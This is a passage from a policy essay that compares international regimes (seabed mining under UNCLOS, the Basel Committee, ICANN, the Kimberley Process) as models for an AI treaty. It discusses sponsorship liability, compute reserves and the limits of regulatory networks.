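The company then proposes an area large enough for two mining operations. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the Authority its survey data on both. The Authority keeps one part as a reserved area and leaves the other to the company. Since the company doesn't know which part it will get, it gains nothing by making one of them worse. Only the Authority's own mining company, developing countries and the firms they sponsor may apply for the reserved areas.

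A commission of experts reviews the plan, including its assessment of environmental effects, and the Authority's Council of 36 member states approves or rejects it. A successful applicant receives a contract for the sole right to explore its part for 15 years, but needs a further contract to mine.

States can also apply, and they need no sponsor because the Convention already binds them. The contractors include private companies, the government of India, Chinese state-owned companies and Interoceanmetal, a joint organisation of Russia, Cuba and four Eastern European countries. The arrangement is called the parallel system because the Authority was also supposed to mine for itself.

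### The Enterprise and the 1994 agreement

Under the 1982 text, the Authority's mining company, the Enterprise, would mine, ship, process and sell minerals. Member states would lend it half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its other borrowing. Contractors would have to supply it with their technology on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy equivalent technology on the open market.

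President Reagan refused to sign the Convention, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. They objected to the cost, the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on companies' metal production. In 1994 the UN General Assembly voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt an agreement that rewrote the disputed parts.

The Enterprise lost most of its advantages. According to Ecolex, a database of environmental law, it must now begin operating through joint ventures. Member states no longer have to finance it, and the Authority's ordinary staff do its work until it has a project. Under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (1994), the Enterprise must seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority may ask contractors to help. A contractor that gave up a reserved area has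 first refusal on any joint venture there, and may eventually apply for the area if the Enterprise does not.

Germany, Britain and Japan then joined the Convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. The Enterprise has not mined anything yet.

Bargaining over the seabed treaty moved power towards companies. Negotiators weakened the part of the Convention closest to public custody because industrial countries would not join otherwise. Negotiators who wanted the United States to join an AI treaty might face similar demands, although governments have stronger military reasons to control AI than they had to control nodules.

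### What a sponsor must do

In 2008 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML) applied to explore reserved areas. Nauru (now Naoero), a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored NORI, and Tonga sponsored TOML. Nauru then began to worry about its liability if something went wrong. It told the Authority that a state sponsoring seabed mining could lose more than it owns, whereas a state that allows mining on land usually risks only what it already has.

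The Council put three general questions about sponsorship to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg. The Chamber's eleven judges answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

They explained that sponsorship exists because the Convention binds only states, while companies do much of the work. The contractor takes on obligations in its contract with the Authority. The sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the contractor meets those obligations, and must make them enforceable under domestic law.

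The Chamber interpreted "ensure" as requiring due diligence, not a guarantee that the contractor will never break a rule. The judges considered it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation, but unsatisfactory to let it escape responsibility just because a private company had acted. The effort required depends on the danger, so mining calls for stricter supervision than exploration. Measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as scientific knowledge improves.

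Sponsoring governments can choose their own measures within limits. They must pass laws and regulations and back them with administrative action, such as active supervision of the contractor. A contract between the government and the contractor is not enough, because outsiders might never see it and could not rely on it against the state. The government's environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's.

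Sponsors also have direct duties, which they must meet whatever the contractor does:

- help the Authority to supervise contractors;
- take precautions when there are plausible signs of danger, even if the science is unsettled;
- apply the best environmental practices;
- make sure that guarantees are in place in case the Authority issues an emergency order to protect the sea;
- give victims of pollution a way to claim compensation.

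The sponsor must also use due diligence to ensure that the contractor assesses environmental effects in advance. The Chamber saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary international law. This gives some support to Druzin and colleagues' argument that states must already guard against AI catastrophe, though the Chamber was describing environmental law.

A sponsoring state is liable for damage by its contractor only if a claimant shows that the state failed in its own duties and that this failure caused the damage. For example, a contractor might do $500 million of damage but be able to pay only $100 million. If the sponsor had good laws and enforced them, it owes nothing, and the remaining $400 million goes unpaid. If it ignored a fault that a competent inspector would have stopped, it could owe the rest. When a contractor has two sponsors, a claimant can generally seek the full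 amount from either. Because some damage might go uncompensated, the Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

Rich and poor sponsoring states have the same basic duties, except that the precautions expected of each may depend on its capabilities. The judges explained that lower standards for poor countries would encourage companies from rich ones to open subsidiaries there for lighter regulation. They warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", an allusion to the flags of convenience under which many ships sail.

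### How thin sponsorship can be

NORI signed its contract in July 2011 and TOML signed in January 2012. Both are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Tonga did not pass a seabed mining law until 2014, and Nauru did not pass one until 2015, although the Chamber had advised that a sponsor's laws should be in force for the whole length of the contract.

Both contracts cover reserved areas, which the Convention set aside so that poorer countries could take part in mining. In a sense Nauru and Tonga do take part, but the parent company raises the money and finds the ships and engineers. A company that applies for a reserved area is supposed to be under its sponsor's effective control. In practice the Authority has generally treated this requirement as met if the sponsor registers and regulates the company, whoever owns the shares.

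A sponsoring state can also use its legal powers on a company's behalf. Under the 1994 agreement, a member state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can give the Authority two years to finish the necessary rules. Nauru did this for NORI in June 2021. The Authority missed the deadline, but one very small country had forced more than 160 other members to negotiate under time pressure.

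Nauru is legally responsible for supervising NORI and also hopes to earn money from NORI's success. Formally, a sponsor's power to refuse puts the decision to mine at level 2 on the control scale. But a sponsor that lacks the staff to judge a plan, or badly wants the income, may approve it with little scrutiny.

### The American route around the Authority

In 1980, two years before diplomats finished the Convention, the US Congress passed its own law for licensing seabed mining in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licences. Congress meant the law to apply until the United States joined a treaty, which it has never done.

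In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up mining under this law. Soon afterwards The Metals Company announced that it would pursue commercial mining through an American subsidiary (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). So the group could seek permission from the United States while NORI and TOML kept their contracts with the Authority.

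In July 2025 the Council began an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts. When the Authority's secretary-general sent a circular about the inquiry, NORI replied that the Council's decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority told NORI that its expert commission wanted more information. NORI asked the commission to clarify its questions and their legal basis, and in June it sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. That case and a parallel one from TOML were the first that contractors had brought against the Authority there.

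On 18 July, the judges unanimously told the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions to NORI (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). They did not suspend the inquiry (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). PINA (2026), a Pacific news service, reports that the Council gave NORI a five-year extension two days later. NORI's original 15-year term was about to run out.

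Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, stresses that the judges had not ordered an extension. It also argues that the sponsorship agreement Nauru and NORI revised in May 2025 shows that NORI was preparing to mine outside the Authority's rules. Under the Convention, NORI can take an international regulator to court, a right that companies seldom get from a treaty between states.

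By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The centre, another opponent of mining, counts more than 40 governments that support a moratorium. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council again put off the mining rules in July. They were still unfinished in October. No contractor can therefore mine commercially under rules the Authority has adopted, and only the exploration half of the system has been tested in practice.

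American licensing has moved faster. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, companies have sought or obtained US rights to an area about half the size of the one the Authority has designated for mining, according to Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026). Some of the claims overlap. NOAA has certified The Metals Company's application to explore, a step towards a licence, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September. In early November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on an exploration licence and a permit to mine, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

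A company that avoids the Authority in this way still needs a government's permission. For an American miner, the decision to start would be at level 2 with or without the Convention. The Convention adds a second regulator, a reserved area and a claim on behalf of other countries.

### The same design for an AI developer

Under a hypothetical treaty, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without a contract from an international AI authority. A Canadian company with an American parent wants to train a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. At the chip speed used earlier, the training run would take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company would need a contract.

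Canada would have to sponsor the company because it is Canadian, and the United States would have to because an American firm controls it. Both would have to show that they had laws on security, reporting and inspection. The company would submit a training plan and a risk assessment, and the authority could turn the company down. If the company broke the rules and caused damage, each sponsor would be liable only for what its own carelessness had caused.

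Copying the rule on reserved areas exactly would require the developer to prepare two blocks of 100,000 chips each and let the authority keep one. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, the second block would cost $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Unlike a mining company, which surrenders a claim to seabed it never owned, the developer would surrender machines it had bought.

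A 10% share would be easier to accept. Seabed law already allows a smaller share for some minerals other than nodules, where applicants may offer the Enterprise a stake of at least 20% in a joint venture instead of a reserved area. Under a 10% rule, the authority could use 10,000 of the developer's chips. In a year they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a run above the treaty's threshold. The authority could offer the computing time to universities and governments in countries without large data centres, or to a joint international lab.

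The reserve would need users from the first day, because idle chip time cannot be recovered and chips become outdated within a few years. Nodules, by contrast, will still be on the seabed if the Enterprise needs a few more decades. The authority would also have to prevent a repeat of what happened to the reserved areas. Otherwise a large developer could register a subsidiary in a small country, obtain sponsorship there, and have the subsidiary apply to use the computing power that the developer had just given up. Checking who owned the applicant would help, as would a rule about who could keep the weights of models trained with that computing power.

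| Control right | Seabed contractor | AI developer under the same design |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the developer | 0, for a private contractor | 0 |
| Holding the main assets | 0: the company owns its ships and equipment | 1 for most chips and the weights; 3 for the reserved tenth |
| Deciding what is mined or trained | 2: the sponsor and the Authority can each refuse | 2 for runs above the threshold |
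| Deciding what is sold or released | 0 | 0, unless the contract adds conditions |
| Knowing what is done | 1, and more where inspectors visit | 1, or 3 with inspectors at the data centre |

The reserved tenth counts as public custody because the authority would direct its use, even if the machines stayed in the developer's building. Custody of the other nine-tenths would not change. Control over training would shift the most, because the company would need permission from both its sponsors and the authority. The seabed design offers little guidance on releasing models, since selling nickel does not make it more dangerous.

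### A powerful country outside the treaty

The Authority has some influence over mining companies because it can offer them an exclusive claim that its members recognise, which helps them raise money. An AI developer already owns its chips under national law and needs no international title to use them. An AI authority would therefore have to offer or withhold something else, such as access to customers or, as in Belfield's plan, a supply of advanced chips.

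International law would place some limits on a country that stayed out. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law obliges the United States to assess the effects of seabed mining in advance and prevent pollution from it, even if the country is not party to the Convention. A government that licenses mining alone also bears the responsibility alone. But the duties Mathlouthi relies on grew out of decades of environmental treaties and court cases. AI has nothing comparable yet, so a country outside an AI treaty would have few customary duties to break.

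Members could apply economic pressure instead. *Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes borrowing from the campaign against illegal fishing, in which countries use port controls, trade measures and limits on subsidies to constrain fleets from states that never joined the fishing agreements. Greenpeace notes that The Metals Company's American subsidiary has an agreement with Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch firm, for the technology it needs. Switzerland and the Netherlands both belong to the Convention and could put pressure on Allseas.

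Port controls would do little against a model that customers reach over the internet. Members of an AI treaty could still refuse to let companies sell unlicensed models in their markets, and some host firms that the chip industry cannot easily replace. Dutch restrictions on the machines that make advanced chips would hurt American developers far more than a closed port would. They would also invite American retaliation, which the Dutch government might be unwilling to face over a training run in another country.

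A contract could at least stop a company from using both systems at once, by providing that a developer loses its rights if any firm in the same group trains above the threshold without a contract. A clear rule of this kind for seabed mining might have spared the Authority some of its dispute with NORI. For AI, the rule would deter only developers whose rights under the treaty were worth more to them than training outside it.

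The seabed regime has survived without the United States for three decades, but for most of that time nobody was ready to mine. US absence would be an immediate problem for an AI treaty. As of October 2025, the United States had more than 13 times as much computing power as the other G7 countries combined, so a training limit that did not cover it would miss most of the private companies the limit was meant for. Members might also relax their own rules to keep developers from moving to the United States, leaving governments with less control than they had planned. Without the United States or China, the design could still give member countries a share of one another's chips, but it probably could not limit the size of the world's largest training runs.

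## The Basel Committee and other networks of regulators

The International Seabed Authority was created by treaty, and its rules apply only to countries that joined. Bank regulators have written common rules for half a century without a treaty. If AI regulators could do the same, states could hold developers to shared standards without making binding promises to one another.

On 26 June 1974 German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had paid it German marks that day and were still waiting for their dollars. A few months later the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the committee of bank supervisors now called the Basel Committee. According to the committee's own history, an early aim was to ensure that no bank operating across borders escaped supervision.

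The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or supervisory authorities. Commercial banks and foreign ministries have no seats. Under its *Charter*, the Committee has no formal authority over its members, and its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and commit to adopting its standards in their domestic rules by an agreed date.

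### From Basel to a bank's balance sheet

The Committee must publish a draft standard for comment, normally for 90 days. Once members agree on the text, they submit major decisions to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. Each jurisdiction then makes its own rule. In the United States, three federal agencies propose a regulation, collect comments and vote. In the European Union, the Parliament and the member governments pass a law. Only the domestic rule binds a bank, and only the bank's own supervisor can punish violations.

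The Committee's best-known standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 accord set a minimum of 8% of the bank's assets after weighting them for risk:

capital required = loan × risk weight × 8%

A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so the bank needed $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage had a weight of 50% and needed $4. With $8 of capital, a bank could therefore lend $100 to a company or $200 to home buyers. Whoever sets the weights strongly influences what banks lend for and how much they earn on their shareholders' money, without owning a bank or approving loans.

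### Banks that measured their own risk

In 1996 the Committee began to let banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Its 2004 framework, Basel II, extended this to loans. A bank estimated how likely a borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the bank knew its loans better than they did, and lower estimates reduced the capital it needed.

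In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used records of individual loans to study what German banks did with this freedom. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

British regulators approved the risk models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in the middle of 2007. Expecting to need less capital, the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend that July. Seven weeks later depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings, and in February 2008 the government nationalised it. The immediate cause of the crisis was the bank's dependence on short-term borrowing, for which Basel set no minimum standard at the time. Ministers took over Northern Rock because supervision had failed, not because an international standard required it. Stricter common rules might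 have kept the bank in private hands.

After the crisis the Committee raised the capital requirements, added rules on short-term funding and set a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk weights. In 2017 it adopted an "output floor", which lets a bank still use its own models where the rules permit them but stops its total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The table applies the 8% ratio to several cases. Large banks now need more than 8%, but the weights work in the same way.

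| A $100 loan | Weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Company loan, 1988 rules | 100% | $8.00 |
| Home mortgage, 1988 rules | 50% | $4.00 |
| Company loan that the bank's own model weights at 40% | 40% | $3.20 |
| The same loan, if all the bank's loans are like it and the floor applies | 72.5% | $5.80 |

### Whether members keep their commitments

A working group of the Basel Committee reported in 1999 that the average capital ratio at large banks in the Group of Ten had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The group could not tell how much of the rise was due to the 1988 accord and how much to pressure from investors.

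In *Governing Finance* (2008), however, the political scientist Andrew Walter found that several East Asian governments adopted international standards after the 1997 financial crisis but often failed to enforce them, which he called "mock compliance". In a 2011 study of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found no robust link between a country's compliance with the Committee's principles for good supervision and the soundness of its banks.

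Since 2012 the Committee has organised peer reviews, in which officials from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the agreed text. In 2014 reviewers found the EU "materially non-compliant" overall and the United States "largely compliant", while every other jurisdiction reviewed by then was "compliant", according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* records that one of the EU's low marks was for its rules on banks' own credit models. The Committee could publish these grades but could not punish anyone.

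Embarrassment has still had some effect. According to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, reviewers identified 98 flaws in national rules, and authorities have dealt with most of them. These were often details that a regulator could correct without a political fight. The last parts of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, are a harder test of whether embarrassment works because they would cost some large banks a lot of money.

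Members had agreed to apply those reforms from January 2023. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that by the end of September 2025 the output floor was in effect in about 80% of member jurisdictions, but the new rules on trading risk in nearly 40%. Canada has indefinitely suspended increases in its output floor. According to Investment Executive, the Canadian regulator blamed uncertainty about when other countries would act.

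The United States has caused much of that uncertainty. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, twice tried to introduce the reforms. According to Banking Dive, his first plan would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 19% and his second by 9%, but neither became final. In March 2026 his successor, Michelle Bowman, proposed a package that would lower requirements overall. The Basel part alone would raise core capital requirements for the largest banks by about 1.4%, but together with changes to stress tests and to the capital surcharge on the biggest banks, the package would reduce them by about 4.8%, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

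The package would also change some weights. In countries that bar regulators from relying on credit ratings, such as the United States, the Basel text normally requires a financially sound company to have listed securities to qualify for a 65% weight. The American proposal would extend that weight to sound companies that are not publicly traded. For a $100 loan to one of them, the basic requirement would be $5.20 instead of $8.

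Barr, who remains a governor, voted against the package. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, counted more than 20 ways in which it materially weakened the Basel standard and feared a "race to the bottom" if other countries copied them. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called the deviations modest and said the largest one is stricter than Basel, because American banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk. She also said that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Bowman told Congress on 1 December to expect a final vote by the end of the year.

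A network can therefore bring its members' rules closer together, but it cannot hold a powerful member to a standard it has decided to weaken. Under a treaty, weakening the standard would at least breach international law. But a treaty might also have kept the United States out, as the seabed rules did.

### Who writes the rules and who answers for them

Critics have long argued that the Committee listens too closely to large banks. Bankers took part in nearly six years of consultation on Basel II, which let the most sophisticated banks measure their own risk. Defenders can reply that regulators need technical advice from the industry, that the Committee normally publishes the comments it receives, and that it tightened the rules after 2008 despite the banks' objections.

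Banks can also wait and lobby at home. Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) described large American banks pressing the Federal Reserve for further changes to a proposal that already aimed to lower their capital requirements. Opponents of Barr's earlier plan had argued that it would weaken American banks against foreign rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. AI developers could make the same argument about safety tests set by a network of regulators or a treaty.

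Poorer countries have had little say in the Committee's standards. Almost every country with internationally active banks adopted the 1988 standard, but the Committee did not admit China, India or Brazil until 2009. It chooses members partly by the importance of their banking sectors and still has none from a low-income country. Outsiders can join a consultative group and comment on drafts, but they have no part in the consensus.

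The Committee also lets unelected officials agree on rules before any parliament has discussed them. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) describes the view that such bodies are part of a wider shift of authority away from direct dealings between states. The usual reply is that national lawmakers and regulators can still refuse a standard, as the American dispute shows. But each refusal means fewer countries share the standard, so a network cannot fully answer this criticism without giving up some of the uniformity it exists to provide.

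### A Basel Committee for AI

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, uses financial regulation as a model for AI. Among other institutions, it proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board, a counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. National authorities would support the new board's work.

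A simple version could start with AI regulators from ten countries agreeing on one standard, that any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must pass tests for its ability to help with cyberattacks before release. Each regulator would turn the standard into a domestic rule, and officials from the other nine would later review that rule. A developer whose model failed the tests would have to improve the model's safeguards or keep it off the market. The developer would deal only with national regulators, and its chips and weights would stay where they were.

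The record of banks' own models is a reason for caution about letting AI developers run the tests. If a developer rates its own model's danger and a low rating means lighter duties, it has the same incentive to underestimate it as a bank estimating its borrowers' chances of default. Regulators could copy the output floor by setting minimum duties for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's test results. They would need such a floor more than bank regulators do, because a bank supervisor can compare a bank's estimates with what happened to thousands of loans, while AI regulators cannot wait for a series of catastrophes to check developers' estimates.

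Members could pressure one another through access to their markets. Barr argued that adopting Basel III would help assure foreign regulators that American banks were held to strong enough standards. This matters because a country can restrict a foreign bank it considers poorly supervised. AI regulators could use market access in the same way, though it would have less effect on models that a developer uses only internally.

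A network of regulators would be a poor way to enforce a cap on training between rivals because it would check rules and could miss a secret training run, as could the plan to certify countries. The Basel Committee's team held discussions with senior officials and technical staff for the 2014 review of the United States, according to *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded*. Officials helping to hide a training run would not reveal it in such discussions.

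Another difficulty is that countries can be slow to turn an agreed standard into law. Regulators can agree on a standard without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and the Committee published its main response to the 2008 crisis by December 2010. But domestic rules took much longer, and the United States has still not adopted the reforms that the Committee completed in 2017. If the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, it would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 over nine years. A FLOP threshold that took that long to reach national law would be useless by the time it took effect.

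### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the nearest thing to a Basel Committee for AI, began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were safety institutes and similar government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (2024) described them as "technical organisations" that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

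After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members under the new name. China is not a member, although its central bank and banking regulator both sit on the Basel Committee.

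The institutes have run several joint tests. In a 2024 trial, different institutes ran similar tests on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. They compared their results because small differences in wording or settings can change a model's score. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how members have since met in Seoul and produced a document on good testing practice.

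This work resembles the technical groundwork for a Basel standard. Regulators cannot apply a common safety test if the same model passes in Tokyo and fails in London. But the network does not set requirements for developers and cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Most of its members lack these powers at home too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, is a testing and standards body, not a licensing authority. The European Commission is the main exception because it enforces the EU's AI Act.

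### Whether domestic power has to come first

The Basel Committee's members could promise to apply a standard because they already supervised banks. Under the committee's charter, membership is still limited to central banks and organisations with direct supervisory authority, and representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions. An AI institute that can only ask developers for cooperation could also agree to a standard, but it could not promise that any developer would follow it.

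A regulator can have authority over firms without a formal power to license them. The Bank of England provided the Committee's first chairman, yet Britain had no general system of statutory bank licences until the Banking Act 1979. Before that, the Bank relied largely on informal pressure, which worked because London's banks depended on its goodwill. An AI institute might gain similar influence if developers needed its approval to win government contracts or buy insurance.

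International coordination can also strengthen domestic control. In 1997 the Committee published 25 principles for effective supervision, and the current 29 cover the powers a supervisor should have. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries against them, which gives a government with a weak supervisor a reason to strengthen it. Similarly, a government that would otherwise have left its AI institute without legal powers might grant them in order to join a network whose members recognise one another's tests.

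In the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, state control would probably come before any agreement among regulators. A network could do little about those developers until both governments had regulators able to refuse a release or a training run. If Congress created such a regulator, American developers would move to level 2 on the control scale before the regulator had agreed on anything with its foreign counterparts.

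## ICANN, the Kimberley Process and agreements that companies sign themselves

Banks can lobby the Basel Committee, but public officials make its decisions. In some other international arrangements, companies help to write the rules or sign them alongside governments. If such an arrangement could hold AI developers to demanding limits, global rules might not require shifting much control to states.

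### A private body with contracts

When someone types an address such as example.org, their computer has to find the machine with that name. The search starts from the root zone, a file that lists every ending, such as .org or .fr, and the servers responsible for it. A company or other organisation called a registry keeps the list of names under each ending, and registrars sell those names to the public. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998, coordinates what goes into the root zone.

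Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government and may not regulate what websites contain. Its power comes from contracts, such as the one it signed in July 2026 with VeriSign, the company that runs .com, for the new domain ending .web. VeriSign had financed the winning $135 million bid for .web ten years earlier.

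ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) puts VeriSign under fairly close supervision, and few AI developers face anything as intrusive. The company must report every month, deposit copies of its registration data with an outside party, get written approval for new services, and follow certain policies that ICANN adopts later. ICANN can audit it twice a year and visit its premises on ten days' notice. If the service fails badly enough, ICANN can put an emergency operator in charge, and VeriSign must hand over the data that operator needs.

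VeriSign still sets its own prices, although it must give notice of increases. ICANN also can't easily remove it. A standard clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Termination by ICANN*, lets ICANN end a contract for a fundamental breach only if the company has failed to fix the problem within 30 days and an arbitrator or court has ruled against it.

The companies under contract also have a large say in the rules. A council with 20 votes, split between two houses, develops policy for domain endings that do not belong to a country. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house. Other businesses, non-commercial groups and an independent appointee share the 13 votes in the other. A policy needs at least a majority in each house, so registries and registrars can block a new rule by voting together. ICANN's board can impose temporary policies without the council, but most of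 ICANN's income comes from these companies' fees.

Governments have only an advisory committee at ICANN. If they agree on their advice, the board needs 60% of its votes to reject it. That is ten of its 16 voting directors, one more than a simple majority. btw.media argues that the real drawbacks of rejecting advice are delay, diplomatic friction and the risk that governments will pursue the same policy through their own laws.

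ICANN's board has gone against governments before. In 2011 it approved .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, over several governments' objections. But it gave way when Brazil and Peru objected to the retailer Amazon getting .amazon, and rejected the company's application in 2014. Three years later an independent panel found that the board had relied on governments' advice without judging the case for itself, and Amazon eventually got the domain.

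### The 2016 transfer

Until 2016 the US government, unlike any other government, held a contract with ICANN and had to authorise every change that VeriSign made to the root zone. It did both through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department.

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up this role and ruled out in advance any replacement led by governments or run by an intergovernmental organisation. Critics in Congress called the plan a giveaway that would help authoritarian governments, and four US states sued to stop it. A federal court in Texas refused to do so, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016 (NTIA, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*, 2016). From 20 October VeriSign no longer needed the government's approval to change the root zone (NTIA, *Quarterly Report on the Transition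 of the Stewardship of the IANA Functions*, 2016). The United States kept a seat on the advisory committee.

The US government's power over the root zone fell from level 2 to level 0 on the control scale, and no other state gained the power it gave up. International governance of a technology can therefore leave states with less control than before.

The power was modest, though. NTIA (2014) denied that the contract had ever let the government control the internet, and its approvals were largely procedural. ICANN is still a Californian corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions. The change also happened without a treaty. Russia, China and some other governments wanted a UN body to take charge, and the transfer weakened their case.

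### Does AI have anything like the root?

Registries accept ICANN's terms because they need a place in the public root. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers, explains in *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) that the public name system can have only one root. With two competing roots, people who clicked on the same link might arrive at different websites. Anyone can set up a private root, but its names would be useless to everybody else. If a registry lost its place in the public root, its names would stop working on almost every computer in the world.

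ICANN has been reluctant to use this leverage against a state. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove .ru from the root. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's single root, because a model works whether or not it appears on anyone's list, and customers do not need to use the same model as each other. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent because only a few companies can make them, but governments already use export controls to decide who may buy them, and developers keep the chips they already have.

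Cloud companies could agree to rent large clusters only to developers that had signed a safety contract. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon build their own models and have invested in other developers, whereas ICANN's bylaws forbid it to compete with the registries it oversees. An agreement among cloud companies to turn a rival away could count as an illegal boycott under US competition law, so the companies would probably want the government's permission first. A developer with its own data centres could ignore the agreement.

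### How the Kimberley Process works

The Kimberley Process gives governments a much larger role. In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone bought weapons with diamonds. Campaigners, including the London group Global Witness, publicised the trade, and diamond companies feared customers would stop buying their stones. African producer countries called a meeting in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000. Governments, companies and campaigners then designed a certification scheme for rough (uncut) diamonds, which began in January 2003.

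The Kimberley Process is not a treaty. Its roughly 60 participants are governments and the European Union, which counts as a single participant, and they decide by consensus. The World Diamond Council, an industry body, and a coalition of civil-society groups attend as observers. They can take part in working groups and review visits but cannot vote.

A parcel of diamonds going from Sierra Leone to Antwerp would pass through these steps:

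1. A licensed digger sells stones to a licensed dealer, who sells them to an exporter.
2. The exporter takes them to a government office. Officials weigh and value the stones, seal them in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate with the weight, the value and the names of the exporter and importer.
3. Officials in Antwerp open the container, compare the stones with the certificate and confirm to Sierra Leone that the parcel has arrived.
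4. Both governments report their trade figures, so that other participants can look for gaps.
5. Whenever the diamonds change hands after that, the seller states on the invoice that they have not financed conflict.

The last step is the industry's own system of warranties. It extends to cut and polished diamonds, which the government certificates do not cover.

Participants in the Kimberley Process may trade rough diamonds only with one another, and customs law enforces this rule. The US Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 bans imports of rough diamonds without a certificate, and an EU regulation does the same. Because the scheme discriminates against countries outside it, members of the World Trade Organization granted it a waiver from their trade rules.

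In 2004 the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. Its exporters could then no longer sell legally in any participating country, an effect that a company's promise printed on an invoice could not have had.

Exports under the scheme are at level 2 on the control scale, since a dealer cannot send a parcel abroad if officials refuse a certificate. The scheme did not require any government to take over a mine. A political agreement, without a treaty, gave states strong power over private trade, which they exercised through ordinary licensing and customs checks.

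### Where it failed

The certificates may have helped some countries. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from about $1 million in 1999 to more than $120 million in 2004. But its civil war ended in 2002, which would have increased legal exports anyway.

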